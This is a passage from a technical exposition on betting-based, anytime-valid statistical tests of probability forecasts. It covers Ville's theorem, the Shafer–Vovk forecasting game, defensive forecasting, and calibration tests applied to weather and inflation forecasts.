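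The failure of the naive method is relevant to asymptotic confidence sequences, a newer class of bounds that *Confidence Horizons* (2026) treats as the time-uniform counterpart of intervals from the central limit theorem. They let a tester use an estimated variance without a known range, and the boundary of Waudby-Smith and colleagues mentioned earlier is one example. But the guarantee of these sequences holds only in the limit, as monitoring starts later and later. If a coin lands heads 1% of the time, a tester would probably have to wait for a good number of heads before relying on such a sequence.

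### Betting intervals at a single sample size

A betting interval can also compete with the classical ones when someone computes it only once, from a completed record. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* compares intervals for independent outcomes between 0 and 1 by their limiting width, meaning the width multiplied by √n as n grows. For α = 0.05 and standard deviation σ, half of this limit is:

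| Interval | Half the limiting width |
| --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 1.36 |
| Empirical Bernstein, Maurer and Pontil (2009) | 2.96σ |
| Bernstein, with σ known | 2.72σ |
| Betting, with suitable stakes | at most 2.72σ |

Maurer and Pontil's interval, the older kind of empirical-Bernstein bound, uses part of the error level to estimate σ, so its constant is larger than Bernstein's. In the limit, it is narrower than Hoeffding's interval only if σ is below about 0.459, which for rain means a probability below 30% or above 70%. The betting interval does at least as well as Bernstein's without knowing σ. All of these intervals are wider than a central-limit interval, whose half-width is 1.96σ/√n, because they guarantee coverage at every sample size.

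In small samples the lower-order terms matter too. Suppose it has rained on 20 of 400 days. Hoeffding's interval for the probability of rain runs up to 11.8% and Maurer and Pontil's up to 10.8%, with both cut off at zero. The betting interval in the previous section, 2.0% to 10.0%, is narrower than both, even though its guarantee covers every day at once. Betting intervals are also the narrowest of those compared in the near-optimality paper's simulations of 0/1 outcomes with means of 0.5 and 0.95.

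The paper also shows that room for improvement is limited. To exclude a wrong mean m, the bettor in that game must multiply the opening unit by about 1/α within n rounds. The best possible growth rate is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log likelihood ratio) between the true distribution and any distribution on the same interval whose mean is on the far side of m. If m is too close to the true mean, the bettor's money cannot grow fast enough, so any valid interval has a minimum width, whatever method produces it. The betting interval's width is at most twice an expression of the same form, with an extra term of order (log n)/n in the required rate.

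For 400 days with a 5% chance of rain, the minimum width is about 2.9 percentage points. The betting interval above is 8 points wide, so a "near-optimal" interval can still be much wider than the minimum at this sample size. Part of the gap comes from the minimum itself, since even the exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson, which inverts the binomial distribution directly, is 4.5 points wide for the same record (3.1% to 7.6%).

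Part of the remaining gap comes from how the bettor behaves near the end. With 400 days to play and a target of 20, a bettor who has reached 20 on day 350 should stop, and one who has only 1 unit on day 390 should bet far more boldly than before. Ordinary betting rules ignore this. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, recalculate the stake each round from the wealth still needed and the rounds still left. For Hoeffding's process with wealth W after t − 1 of n rounds, the next λ is

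√(8 log(1/(αW))/(n − t + 1)),

or zero if W has already reached 1/α. This is the formula for tuning a line, applied afresh to the rest of the game.

Suppose the one-sided test runs for 400 days and the running error S_t is 10 after day 300. With λ fixed at 0.245, the bettor's 1 unit has grown to 1.22, and S_t must reach 24.5 by day 400 for the test to reject. A bettor who recalculates λ needs to multiply the money by 16.4 in the remaining 100 days and raises λ to 0.473, so S_t only has to reach 21.8. Voráček and Orabona prove that the recalculated test rejects whenever Hoeffding's does and sometimes when it does not, so the resulting intervals are never wider. Their full method also adapts to the variance, and the width of its intervals is optimal up to a factor tending to 1. However, the bettor must fix the horizon n in advance, and the method has no advantage after day n.

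### When the sample size is known

These bounds are most clearly looser than classical ones when the sample size is fixed and an exact or nearly exact distribution is available. For a fair coin tossed 400 times, the exact binomial test rejects at a running error of 21 in either direction, against 30.4 for the normal mixture. A tester who wants to look after every toss, but will certainly stop at 400, can also do better than the mixture. By the reflection principle for Brownian motion, a constant boundary of about 22.4 has roughly a 5% chance of being crossed by then. Group-sequential methods, common in clinical trials, use such calculations for a planned set of looks. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that these methods give tighter intervals than theirs, but point out that the methods rely on exact discrete distributions or normal approximations and don't support continuous monitoring.

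The loss in power can be large. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, consider 100 normal observations with variance 1 and test a mean of 0 against a mean of 0.3 at the 5% level. The ordinary z-test, which does not require knowing the alternative, detects the difference with probability 91%. A bettor who knows the alternative and uses the likelihood ratio reaches the rejection threshold of 20 within 100 observations with probability 79%, and a randomised final decision raises the probability of rejection to 84%. A bettor who has to estimate the alternative along the way succeeds with probability only 47%.

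Koning and van Meer argue that this loss of power comes from the usual choice of bet and isn't required for validity at every stopping time. Their construction starts with any fixed-sample test at level α. After each observation, the tester calculates the probability, under the hypothesis and given the data so far, that the test will reject at the end. This probability starts at α and is a martingale, so dividing it by α gives a test martingale that starts at 1. After the last observation, the test martingale equals 1/α if the original test rejects and 0 if not. The tester can stop at any time with valid evidence, and has the same power as the original test if they wait until the end.

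For a forecaster who says 0.5 every day, the one-sided normal test at the 5% level rejects on day 400 if the running error S_t is at least 16.4. If S_t is 15 on day 200 and the forecasts are right, the chance of ending above that limit is about 42%. Dividing this chance by 5% gives a wealth of 8.4. If data collection stops there, Koning and van Meer suggest using the 42% as the significance level for a further test on new data, which keeps the error level of the whole procedure at 5%.

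The drawback is that certainty usually comes late. With normal data, wealth stays below 1/α until the final observation, since one extreme value could still reverse the result. A rule that Lan and co-authors proposed in 1982 rejects earlier, as soon as the conditional probability passes some γ below 1. By Ville's inequality, the error rate is at most α/γ, so the final test has to run at level γα to keep the error rate at or below α. In Koning and van Meer's example, setting γ = 0.9 lowers the final test's power from 91.2% to 90.4%, which seems a small loss for the chance to stop early. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) shows that the power of a test with such a threshold can't exceed that of the fixed-sample test at level α, and matches it only at γ = 1, when early rejection is impossible.

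Besides power at a fixed sample size, tests can also be compared by the average number of observations they use. A sequential test can stop well before the planned sample size when the evidence is strong and continue past it when the evidence is weak. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) compares sequential and fixed-sample tests for a regression in which the fixed-sample test needs 2,676 observations to detect the smallest effect of interest with 95% power. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the sequential test stopped after 1,806 observations on average, with a median of 1,616, and detected the effect in every run. In a second case, where the fixed design collected more data than it needed, the sequential test stopped after 515 observations on average.

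## Bounds without a true probability distribution

The bounds so far compare forecasts with a true conditional probability r_t. The meaning of r_t is clear in a town where rain depends only on yesterday's weather, but much less clear for an election, which happens once and whose winner came from a distribution nobody can state. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance, anyone can still bet at those odds, and such bets are all we need to test the forecasts.

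### The forecasting game

In books published in 2001 and 2019, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk based a theory of probability on betting. Their basic game has three players, a forecaster, a sceptic and reality, meaning whatever produces the outcomes. The sceptic starts with capital M_0 = 1, and each round goes as follows.

1. The forecaster announces p_t.
2. The sceptic buys s_t tickets at a price of p_t each. A ticket pays 1 if y_t = 1 and nothing otherwise. The number s_t can be a fraction, or negative if the sceptic sells tickets.
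3. Reality chooses y_t, which is 0 or 1.
4. The sceptic's capital becomes M_t = M_{t−1} + s_t(y_t − p_t).

The sceptic must choose s_t so that capital stays at or above zero whatever the outcome. These are the direct bets from earlier, with s_t = λ_t M_{t−1}, but without assuming a true probability distribution. The rounds can be elections in different countries, the forecaster need not follow any rule, and the forecasts may affect the outcomes, since voters sometimes react to them.

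*Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) treats the sceptic's capital as the degree to which the forecasts have failed. It suggests using Harold Jeffreys's scale for Bayes factors, on which capital between 10 and about 32 is strong evidence against the forecaster and capital above 100 is decisive. We still need a version of Cournot's principle to draw any conclusion from the game, because a sceptic who turns 1 into 20 may have been lucky. The principle is that we should not expect an event to happen if we named it in advance and it has a low probability.

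We can still test the forecasts in this game, but we can't answer the other question from the first section, which was how large their average bias is. That bias was the average of r_i − p_i, and there is no longer any r_i.

### Upper probability

The upper probability of an event is the least starting capital with which the sceptic can guarantee having at least 1 if the event happens, whatever the forecaster and reality do. (Strictly, it is the infimum of such amounts.)

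For example, the event that the first three forecasts are all at most 0.5 and the first three outcomes are all 1 has upper probability exactly 1/8. A sceptic who starts with 1/8 and stakes everything on each outcome being 1 at least doubles their capital each time if the event happens, so they end with at least 1. If a forecast is above 0.5, the event can no longer happen and the sceptic can stop. A smaller starting capital isn't enough, because the forecasts might all be 0.5 and the outcomes might be fair coin tosses. The event would then have probability 1/8, and the sceptic's expected capital would stay at its starting value, which is too low to guarantee a capital of 1 whenever the event happens.

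By contrast, "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will stay dry tomorrow" both have upper probability 1, because the forecaster might give either one probability 1, and a ticket on it would then cost as much as it pays. Upper probabilities can be small only for events in which the outcomes disagree with the forecasts.

Ville's inequality follows almost immediately in this setting. If a strategy starts with capital 1 and never risks debt, the event that its capital ever reaches b has upper probability at most 1/b, because a sceptic can start with 1/b, make the same bets at 1/b of the size, and stop on reaching 1.

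The straight-line bound also becomes a fact about capital. With the explicit bet from Vovk's proof of Hoeffding's inequality,

M_t ≥ exp(λS_t − λ²t/8)

for every possible sequence of forecasts and outcomes, with no averaging over what might have happened. With λ = 0.245, if the running error ever reaches the line 12.24 + 0.0306t, the sceptic has at least 20 times the opening capital. The event of ever reaching the line therefore has upper probability at most 5%. The same bet works if the outcomes are vote shares between 0 and 1 and the forecaster announces only expected values.

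A forecasting system is a rule that turns past outcomes into the next forecast, and so determines a distribution for the whole sequence. *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) proves that, for every event of practical interest, the upper probability equals the highest probability of the event under any forecasting system. Half of the proof applies the usual form of Ville's inequality to the sceptic's capital. The other half is harder, and implies that a sceptic can match, as closely as they like, any probability bound that holds for all forecasting systems.

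### Forecasts that change before the election

Election forecasters usually update their forecasts daily, so a single election can provide many bets. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) describes a game in which the sceptic buys tickets at today's price and sells them at tomorrow's.

Suppose a forecaster keeps moving a candidate's chance of winning between 40% and 60%. A sceptic can put all their capital into tickets that pay 1 if the candidate wins, buying at 0.4 and selling at 0.6. Tickets on the opponent then cost 0.4, so the sceptic buys those and sells them at 0.6 when the forecast returns to 40%. Each swing multiplies the sceptic's capital by 1.5, so eight swings multiply it by about 25.6, which discredits the forecaster before the election takes place.

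Yet the forecaster has been coherent. Coherence, which Bruno de Finetti put at the centre of subjective probability, rules out forecasts that let someone win without risking a loss. Vovk proves that revised forecasts never break a natural version of this rule if the forecaster may learn new things between forecasts and never gives a possible outcome probability zero. Each swing might have been a response to real news, and the sceptic who bought at 0.4 risked seeing the price fall to 0.2. Testing forecasts against reality therefore requires bets that risk a small loss for a chance of a large gain.

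### Ville's theorem

Ville's inequality limits what a betting strategy can achieve. In the same thesis, Ville also proved that an event has probability zero under a distribution P if and only if there is a betting strategy whose wealth is a nonnegative martingale under P that starts at 1 and grows without limit whenever the event happens. Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2023), in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*, give a construction that leads to a short proof.

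1. Suppose such a martingale exists. It reaches every level b when the event happens, so by Ville's inequality the event has probability at most 1/b for every b, and hence zero.
2. Conversely, suppose the event has probability zero. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a stopping rule that is sure to stop if the event happens but has probability at most 2^−n of ever stopping.
3. For each n, the bettor buys a ticket that pays 1 if rule n ever stops. At fair prices the tickets cost at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 in total.
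4. If the event happens, every ticket pays, so the bettor's wealth grows without limit.

The law of large numbers is an example. If the forecasts are right, the average error S_t/t tends to zero with probability 1, so some strategy must make the bettor infinitely rich whenever it does not. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe one. The sceptic stakes a fixed fraction ε of capital on y_t = 1 in every round. If capital never exceeds C, then

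S_t/t ≤ log(C)/(εt) + ε

on every path, for ε up to 0.5. An average error that keeps returning to a level above ε therefore makes the sceptic infinitely rich. Spreading the money over many values of ε, in both directions, covers average errors of every size.

The theorem also covers events with positive probability. If a conventional test rejects the forecasts on an event with probability below α, some betting strategy multiplies its starting capital by more than 1/α whenever that event happens. Betting can therefore reproduce any conventional test of a single distribution.

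### Hypotheses with many distributions

Ville's theorem doesn't carry over directly to a hypothesis that contains many distributions. In an example adapted from Ruf and colleagues, distribution P_n gives probability 1/2 to a permanent drought and probability 1/2 to a single wet day after exactly n dry ones. The hypothesis is that one of these distributions is true, for some unknown n. A permanent drought has probability 1/2 under every P_n, but no strategy whose capital is a test supermartingale under every P_n doubles the bettor's money in a drought.

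No such strategy exists. A rule that is sure to stop in a drought must stop after some number m of dry days. If n is at least m, the first m days are certain to be dry under P_n, so the rule is certain to stop whether or not the drought is permanent.

Publishing the forecasts removes this difficulty. A forecaster who uses P_n forecasts 0 for n days and then 0.5, and a sceptic who sees the 0.5 can stake everything on a dry day. Many distributions could have produced the forecasts, but the odds for each round are public.

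When no forecasts are available to give the odds, Ruf and colleagues replace the probability of an event with what they call its inverse capital measure. Each stopping rule that is sure to stop if the event happens has a highest probability of stopping under any distribution in the hypothesis, and the measure is the infimum of these values over all such rules. It is 1 for the drought, and it can be 1 even for an event with probability zero under every distribution. The composite version of Ville's theorem is that this measure is zero if and only if some e-process grows without limit whenever the event happens.

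The theorem needs e-processes because a supermartingale must be fair or unfavourable in every round under every distribution in the hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues note that, for some hypotheses, only processes that never increase meet this condition.

The running error provides a milder example. Suppose the hypothesis allows forecasts to be too low on some days, as long as the accumulated bias is never positive. Then exp(λS_t − λ²t/8), with positive λ, isn't a supermartingale, because its expected value can rise on a day when the forecast is too low. But S_t is never above its chance part, so this process always lies below

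exp(λ × [chance part] − λ²t/8),

which is a test supermartingale. Each distribution in the hypothesis has its own such supermartingale, and this is enough to make the original process an e-process. The straight-line bound therefore still holds.

### Dawid's prequential principle

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only by the forecasts made and the outcomes seen. He called this the prequential principle. It suits election forecasters, because nobody knows what they would have said if earlier elections had gone differently.

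Ordinary significance tests can violate the principle. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) gives an example in which a quantity is 4 every day, and from the second day two forecasters always predict a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. One gets the mean by halving yesterday's value, and the other would use 2 whatever had happened. A tester then calculates how likely a value of 4 or more on day 10 was at the outset, and gets about 0.03% under the first forecaster's model and 2.3% under the second's. The two have made the same forecasts since day 2 and seen the same outcomes, but the test treats them differently because their forecasts would have differed if the outcomes had been different.

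Bounds on the running error satisfy the prequential principle because they use only the forecasts p_t and the outcomes y_t. This includes the Poisson case, since its variance comes from the forecasts.

### Defensive forecasting

Suppose instead that the sceptic has to commit to a betting rule before hearing the forecast. The rule is a function s_t(p), the number of tickets the sceptic will buy if the forecast is p. Vovk and colleagues proved in 2005 that if this function is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcomes are. The proof for one round has three cases.

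1. If s_t(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1. The error y_t − 1 is zero or negative, so the sceptic cannot gain.
2. If s_t(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0. The error is zero or positive, and the sceptic is selling tickets or doing nothing, so again there is no gain.
3. Otherwise s_t is positive at 0 and negative at 1. By the intermediate value theorem, it is zero at some p in between. At that forecast the sceptic does not bet.

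A computer can find the third kind of forecast by repeatedly halving the interval. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey algorithms that use this step, which they say correct past mistakes and require no knowledge of the future. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to vector outcomes, as in an election with several candidates.

The resulting forecasts can be absurd. If the sceptic always bets that forecasts are too low, the forecaster says 1 every day. If the sceptic makes small bets in both directions from two equal accounts, the forecaster in effect says 1 when the running error is positive and 0 when it is negative. Starting with a forecast of 0, and saying 0 whenever the running error is zero, this amounts to repeating yesterday's outcome:

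| Day | Forecast p_t | Outcome y_t | Running error S_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The running error S_t always equals the latest outcome, so it stays between 0 and 1. This forecaster is certain to pass every test in the earlier sections whose boundary for S_t is above 1. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities has up to a 5% chance of failing the same test.

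A slightly different sceptic would ruin the first forecaster. Tickets on rain are free when the forecast is 0, so a sceptic who took enough of them could make any amount of money on the first wet day after a dry one.

Forecasts become more reasonable when the sceptic's bets depend on p. Vovk and colleagues consider a sceptic who looks for errors among past forecasts close to the current one, which is a test of calibration, the subject of the next section. The forecaster's answer is to find a p for which

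[sum over past days of exp(−(p − p_i)²/(4σ²)) × (y_i − p_i)] = 0,

where σ sets how close is close. In other words, the forecaster chooses a p at which errors on similar past forecasts cancel. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, these forecasts were almost indistinguishable from ones based on the frequency of heads so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, they moved down fairly quickly.

The theorem requires continuity. Suppose the sceptic buys one ticket if the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, and reality chooses 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The sceptic then gains at least 0.5 in every round, whatever the forecast, because s_t jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero. Reality's rule comes from a counterexample by Dawid. Vovk and colleagues reply that nobody who measures forecasts with finite precision could carry out such a strategy, since it has to distinguish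 0.5 from numbers arbitrarily close to it. A forecaster can also add a little randomness, so that reality cannot react to the exact number. But *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) proves that reality and the sceptic can still defeat a forecaster who randomises over finite sets of values.

### What a forecaster shows by passing

A forecaster who knows a test in advance may be able to pass it without knowing anything about the outcomes. This applies to other tests as well as betting strategies. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reviews results showing that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test that respects Dawid's principle and rarely rejects the truth.

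The argument for finite tests uses a minimax theorem. It treats the test as a game in which nature picks a distribution and the forecaster picks a theory. If the forecaster knows nature's choice, announcing it passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem lets us reverse the order of the moves, so the forecaster can choose a theory at random in a way that passes with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε, whatever distribution nature picks.

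Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* that such results prove a winning scheme exists without showing how to construct it. Defensive forecasting provides a construction, but only for continuous strategies that the forecaster can see beforehand.

One reply is to require a complete theory from the forecaster at the start, including what it would predict after events that never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, though they don't claim that such a forecaster is likely to fail. The requirement violates Dawid's principle, and few election forecasters could meet it.

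The tester can also keep the test secret. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a forecaster who knows which tests are possible and how likely each is can randomise so that, for any given sequence of outcomes, the test drawn is unlikely to reject. The forecaster can fare much worse if the outcomes depend on which test was drawn, but election results don't depend on that. A secret test seems more useful when the forecaster can't guess what it might be, because no single forecasting scheme passes all prequential tests at once.

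The most practical reply to a defensive forecaster is to bet using the forecasts of a better-informed rival. If the rival's forecast is q, the likelihood-ratio bet described earlier is zero only when the forecaster also announces q. A defensive forecaster who sees the betting rule in advance can therefore avoid the bet by announcing q, but then passes the test using the rival's knowledge. If the rival keeps q sealed until the forecaster has announced a forecast, the forecaster can't copy it.

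Two forecasters who keep disagreeing can't both go on passing. Vovk calls this Jeffreys's law, and a simple pair of bets shows why it holds on every path. Let one sceptic bet against p_t and another against q_t, both using the midpoint (p_t + q_t)/2 as the rival forecast. If the two forecasters gave probabilities a and b to the outcome that occurred, the product of the sceptics' capitals is multiplied by

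((a + b)/2)²/(ab),

which is greater than 1 unless a = b.

For the lazy forecaster and the informed one, who looks at yesterday's weather, this factor is at least 1.02 every day, whatever the outcome. After 291 days the product is at least 400, so at least one of the sceptics must have at least 20 times their starting capital. If the informed forecaster's probabilities are right, the sceptic betting against them has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level.

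## Testing whether forecasts are calibrated

A rain forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 90% of the days for which they say 90%, on about 10% of the days for which they say 10%, and so on. This requirement is modest, since a forecaster who says 40% every day meets it in the long run if 40% of days are wet. But a running error near zero doesn't show that a forecaster is calibrated, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

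Suppose a forecaster says 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half, when the true probabilities are 80% and 20%. A typical record of 400 days looks like this:

| Forecast | Days | Wet days implied by the forecasts | Actual wet days | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 160 | −20 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| All | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The forecaster is overconfident every day, but the running error is zero, and more data won't help because the expected errors keep cancelling.

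Errors can also cancel over time, though this is easier to catch. A forecaster who always says 50%, and is 10 points too low for a year and then 10 points too high for a year, ends with a running error near zero, so a tester who looks only at the end will probably miss the problem. Checking daily will probably lead the tester to reject the forecasts in the first year, because with a steady bias of 10 points the running error meets the normal mixture boundary after roughly 235 days.

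### Choosing which days to bet on

To expose the overconfident forecaster, a tester can bet only on days when p_t is at least 0.8. Wealth stays the same on other days, and the bets are fair if the forecasts are right, so wealth is still a test martingale. The choice of days can depend on anything known before the outcome, such as the forecast, the season or yesterday's weather.

In the example, a bettor whose rival forecast is 80% on those days multiplies their wealth by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, when it rains and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 when it doesn't. After 160 wet days and 40 dry ones, one unit has grown to about 7,200. A bettor who doesn't know which rival forecast to use, and spreads the opening unit evenly over all of them, still ends with about 500.

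The curved bounds also apply to the sum of errors on the chosen days, provided that only those days count as time steps. In this example, they would narrowly fail to reject calibration. Even a normal mixture boundary tuned to the 200th chosen day is as high as 21.5 on that day, because it does not account for the low variance of 90% forecasts.

The choice of which forecasts to test must not depend on the outcome. If a tester examines only days when heavy rain fell, every forecast that gave heavy rain a probability below 100% will look too low, however good the forecaster. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) therefore requires any condition used to select forecasts to be known when the forecast is issued. Henzi and Ziegel argue that this is a minor restriction in practice, because learning which forecast to trust under some condition helps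 only people who can recognise the condition beforehand.

A tester who wants to try ten conditions can divide the opening unit equally among ten bettors, one per condition. If only one bettor does well, that bettor has to multiply their share by about 200, instead of 20, for the test to reject.

Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, used such bets to audit quantile forecasts of sales at 1,115 stores of the Rossmann chain, made by Chronos-2, a large time-series model. A 70% quantile forecast is a figure that sales should stay at or below with probability 70%, so a tester can treat "at or below" as the outcome and bet as if its forecast probability were always 0.7. Bettors who used a constant betting direction rarely rejected the forecasts at the middle quantile levels. Bettors who knew whether a store was running a promotion, or whether the day was a Saturday, rejected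 them far more often.

Antonov and colleagues prove that if forecasts are calibrated given what a bettor knows, no strategy based on that knowledge has positive expected growth in log wealth, even if someone with more information could detect the errors. Such a bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting the forecasts. More information doesn't always help, because a bettor who follows many features has to learn how to use them, and one who follows only the most informative feature may reject the forecasts sooner.

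### From a whole distribution to one number

Forecasts of temperature or inflation often take the form of a whole distribution. Let G_t(y) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of y or less. The probability integral transform is this function evaluated at the actual outcome:

u_t = G_t(y_t).

If the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is normal with mean 15°C and standard deviation 3°C, and the temperature turns out to be 18°C, then u_t is 0.84.

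If the forecast distribution is right, u_t is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, it is below 0.3 exactly when the outcome falls in the lowest 30% of the distribution, which happens with probability 30%. Forecasts of rainfall amounts need an adjustment, because they may give a positive probability to no rain. If that probability is 60%, the tester draws u_t uniformly at random between 0 and 0.6 after a dry day.

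Many weather forecasts are ensembles, or sets of perhaps 50 simulated outcomes. To test them, the tester ranks the actual outcome among the simulated ones. If the forecasts are calibrated, every rank is equally likely. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, explain how to read a histogram of these ranks. A U shape means that outcomes fall outside the ensemble too often, so the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

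To rank forecasts of a whole map, one must first reduce each map to a single number. Allen and colleagues recommend using several simple summaries, such as the map's average and its variance. An older method counts how many maps each map equals or exceeds at every point. When there are many points, hardly any map exceeds another everywhere, so most maps tie, and breaking the ties at random gives a flat histogram regardless of the quality of the forecasts.

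### Betting against uniformity

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) calls a sequence of forecasts calibrated if each u_t is uniform given the earlier values available when the forecaster issued the forecast. For forecasts one round ahead, this means the u_t are independent and uniform.

Since fair bets are likelihood ratios and the uniform density is 1, any probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a fair bet that multiplies wealth by f(u_t). Someone who thinks the forecasts are too wide might use f(u) = 6u(1 − u), which multiplies wealth by 1.5 if u_t is 0.5 and by only 0.285 if u_t is 0.05.

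A tester rarely knows the right shape, so before each bet Arnold and colleagues estimate it by fitting a beta density to the earlier values by maximum likelihood. Beta densities can be sloped, humped or U-shaped. They place no bets in the first ten rounds, when the estimates would be unstable. A second version uses a kernel density estimate, in effect a smoothed histogram, which can take more complicated shapes but needs more data.

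They compared these bets with classical tests on 360 simulated forecasts, using a 5% error level and 5,000 repetitions. The outcomes were normal with mean 0, and the forecasts had various errors in mean and spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of the u_t and the uniform one, was better at detecting bias, while the betting tests were better at detecting a wrong spread. For ensembles of 20, a beta-binomial version of the bets was more sensitive than the chi-square test.

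Betting did better here than against the z-test in the section on classical inequalities, but the z-test is the best possible test for its problem, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a general-purpose one. The result also depended on rejecting as soon as the wealth crossed the threshold. When Arnold and colleagues used only the final wealth, the betting tests rejected less often than the classical ones.

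### German weather stations

Arnold and colleagues also tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations, 24 to 72 hours ahead. A statistical model produced these forecasts by correcting the bias and spread of a 50-member European ensemble. The model was fitted to data up to 2008, leaving about 1,900 days per station for evaluation. The first 366 of these days were used to make an initial guess for the bets.

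The uncorrected ensembles failed almost at once. For 24-hour precipitation on the island of Helgoland, the bettor's wealth passed 10^8 after 19 days. The corrected forecasts did better, but many also failed. At Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than the 24-hour forecasts implied, and the bettor's wealth grew mainly in the first half of each year. The statistical correction used separate settings for April to September and October to March, which didn't match this pattern.

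The 24-hour wind forecasts for Schwerin are a real example of errors cancelling over time. The histogram for the whole period looks nearly flat, and the bettor's final wealth is close to zero. But at the end of 2011 the bettor's wealth was above 10^7, which is valid evidence against the forecasts, with a p-value below 10^−7. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed at about that time. The bettor had learned the old direction and lost the money by continuing to bet on it.

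A tester who suspects such a change can start a new product of bets. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses one that begins at a later time τ, and Ville's inequality applies to it with the usual threshold of 1/α. This guarantee covers only a single starting time. Starting a new product every day and watching the highest one would repeat the earlier mistake of adding a new bettor every day, unless the products split one unit of starting capital.

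### Forecasts that overlap

A forecaster who looks three months ahead issues the April forecast in January, and has issued the May and June forecasts by the time the April figure arrives. A price shock in April can make all three wrong in the same direction, so even a calibrated forecaster's errors may be dependent.

The simple product of bets then fails. Suppose a forecaster looks two months ahead. In January they say inflation has a 50% chance of exceeding 2% in March, and in February they say the same about April. Both forecasts are right given what anyone knew at the time, but a shock in March decides both months, so the two outcomes are always the same. A bettor stakes everything on "above" both times. Each bet is fair by itself, but they win or lose together, so the product is 4 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, which gives it an expected value of 2.

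The bettor can fix this by keeping h separate accounts for forecasts h rounds ahead. With h = 2, one account bets on March, May and July, and the other on April, June and August. The bettor then knows the result of an account's last bet before placing its next one, so each account's product is a test supermartingale across the rounds that account bets on. The average of the h products has an expected value of at most 1 on any date fixed in advance.

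The expected average of the accounts can still exceed 1 at a stopping time. In the example, suppose the tester stops in March if the first bet loses and in April if it wins. If it loses, the accounts hold 0 and 1, because the April bet is still open, and their average is 0.5. If it wins, both accounts hold 2 by April. The expected average is therefore (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. The tester has gained by leaving out a bet that was already certain to lose. Arnold and colleagues show that the expected value is at most 1 if the tester also counts the outcomes of the next h − 1 rounds, but the tester must then wait for those outcomes before announcing a result.

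To reject at once, they use a higher threshold. Ville's inequality limits the highest wealth that each account ever reaches. The test averages these h running maxima and rejects when the average reaches e × log(h)/α, where e is about 2.718:

| Rounds ahead | Factor e × log(h) | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.99 | 60 | 299 |
| 6 | 4.87 | 97 | 487 |
| 12 | 6.75 | 135 | 675 |

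The factor comes from a result of Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang on averaging p-values, which applies because the reciprocal of each running maximum is a p-value. Some such factor is necessary because a running maximum can have an infinite expected value, as it does for the doubling bettor. Capping each maximum at hc doesn't change whether the average of all h reaches c. A capped maximum has an expected value of at most 1 + log(hc), which is where the logarithm of h comes from.

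For h = 2, the factor is e × log 2, or 1.88, which is slightly too small. Two p-values can depend on each other in such a way that averaging them requires a factor of 2. A factor of 2 is always enough, because the average of two maxima can reach a level only if at least one of them does.

Henzi and Ziegel's alternative allows for the worst possible outcome of every open bet. Each account has at most one open bet, so the tester can multiply the average wealth by the smallest factor that any of these bets could still produce, and reject if the result is at least 1/α. If the average wealth is 100 and the worst open bet could reduce an account to 30% of its value, the tester counts the average as 30.

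This works well for cautious bets. If no bet can lose more than half an account, the correction is a factor of 2 at any horizon, much less than the 6.75 for forecasts twelve rounds ahead. But the density 6u(1 − u) falls to zero at both ends, so a single open bet of that kind would reduce the corrected wealth to zero. Smaller bets avoid this but take longer to detect errors.

### Nine models of inflation

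Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied these tests to monthly forecasts of annual consumer price inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Using data through April 2025, they evaluated 470 one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States (starting in 1986), 305 for Switzerland (2000) and 175 for the euro area (late 2010). They re-estimated the models each month on the data up to that month, to imitate real-time monitoring.

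Four of the nine models use only past inflation:

- The no-change forecast is a normal distribution around the latest value.
- The rolling mean is a normal distribution around the average of the last 20 months.
- The empirical no-change forecast uses the last 20 values themselves as an ensemble.
- The autoregressive model predicts the next change in inflation from the latest one.

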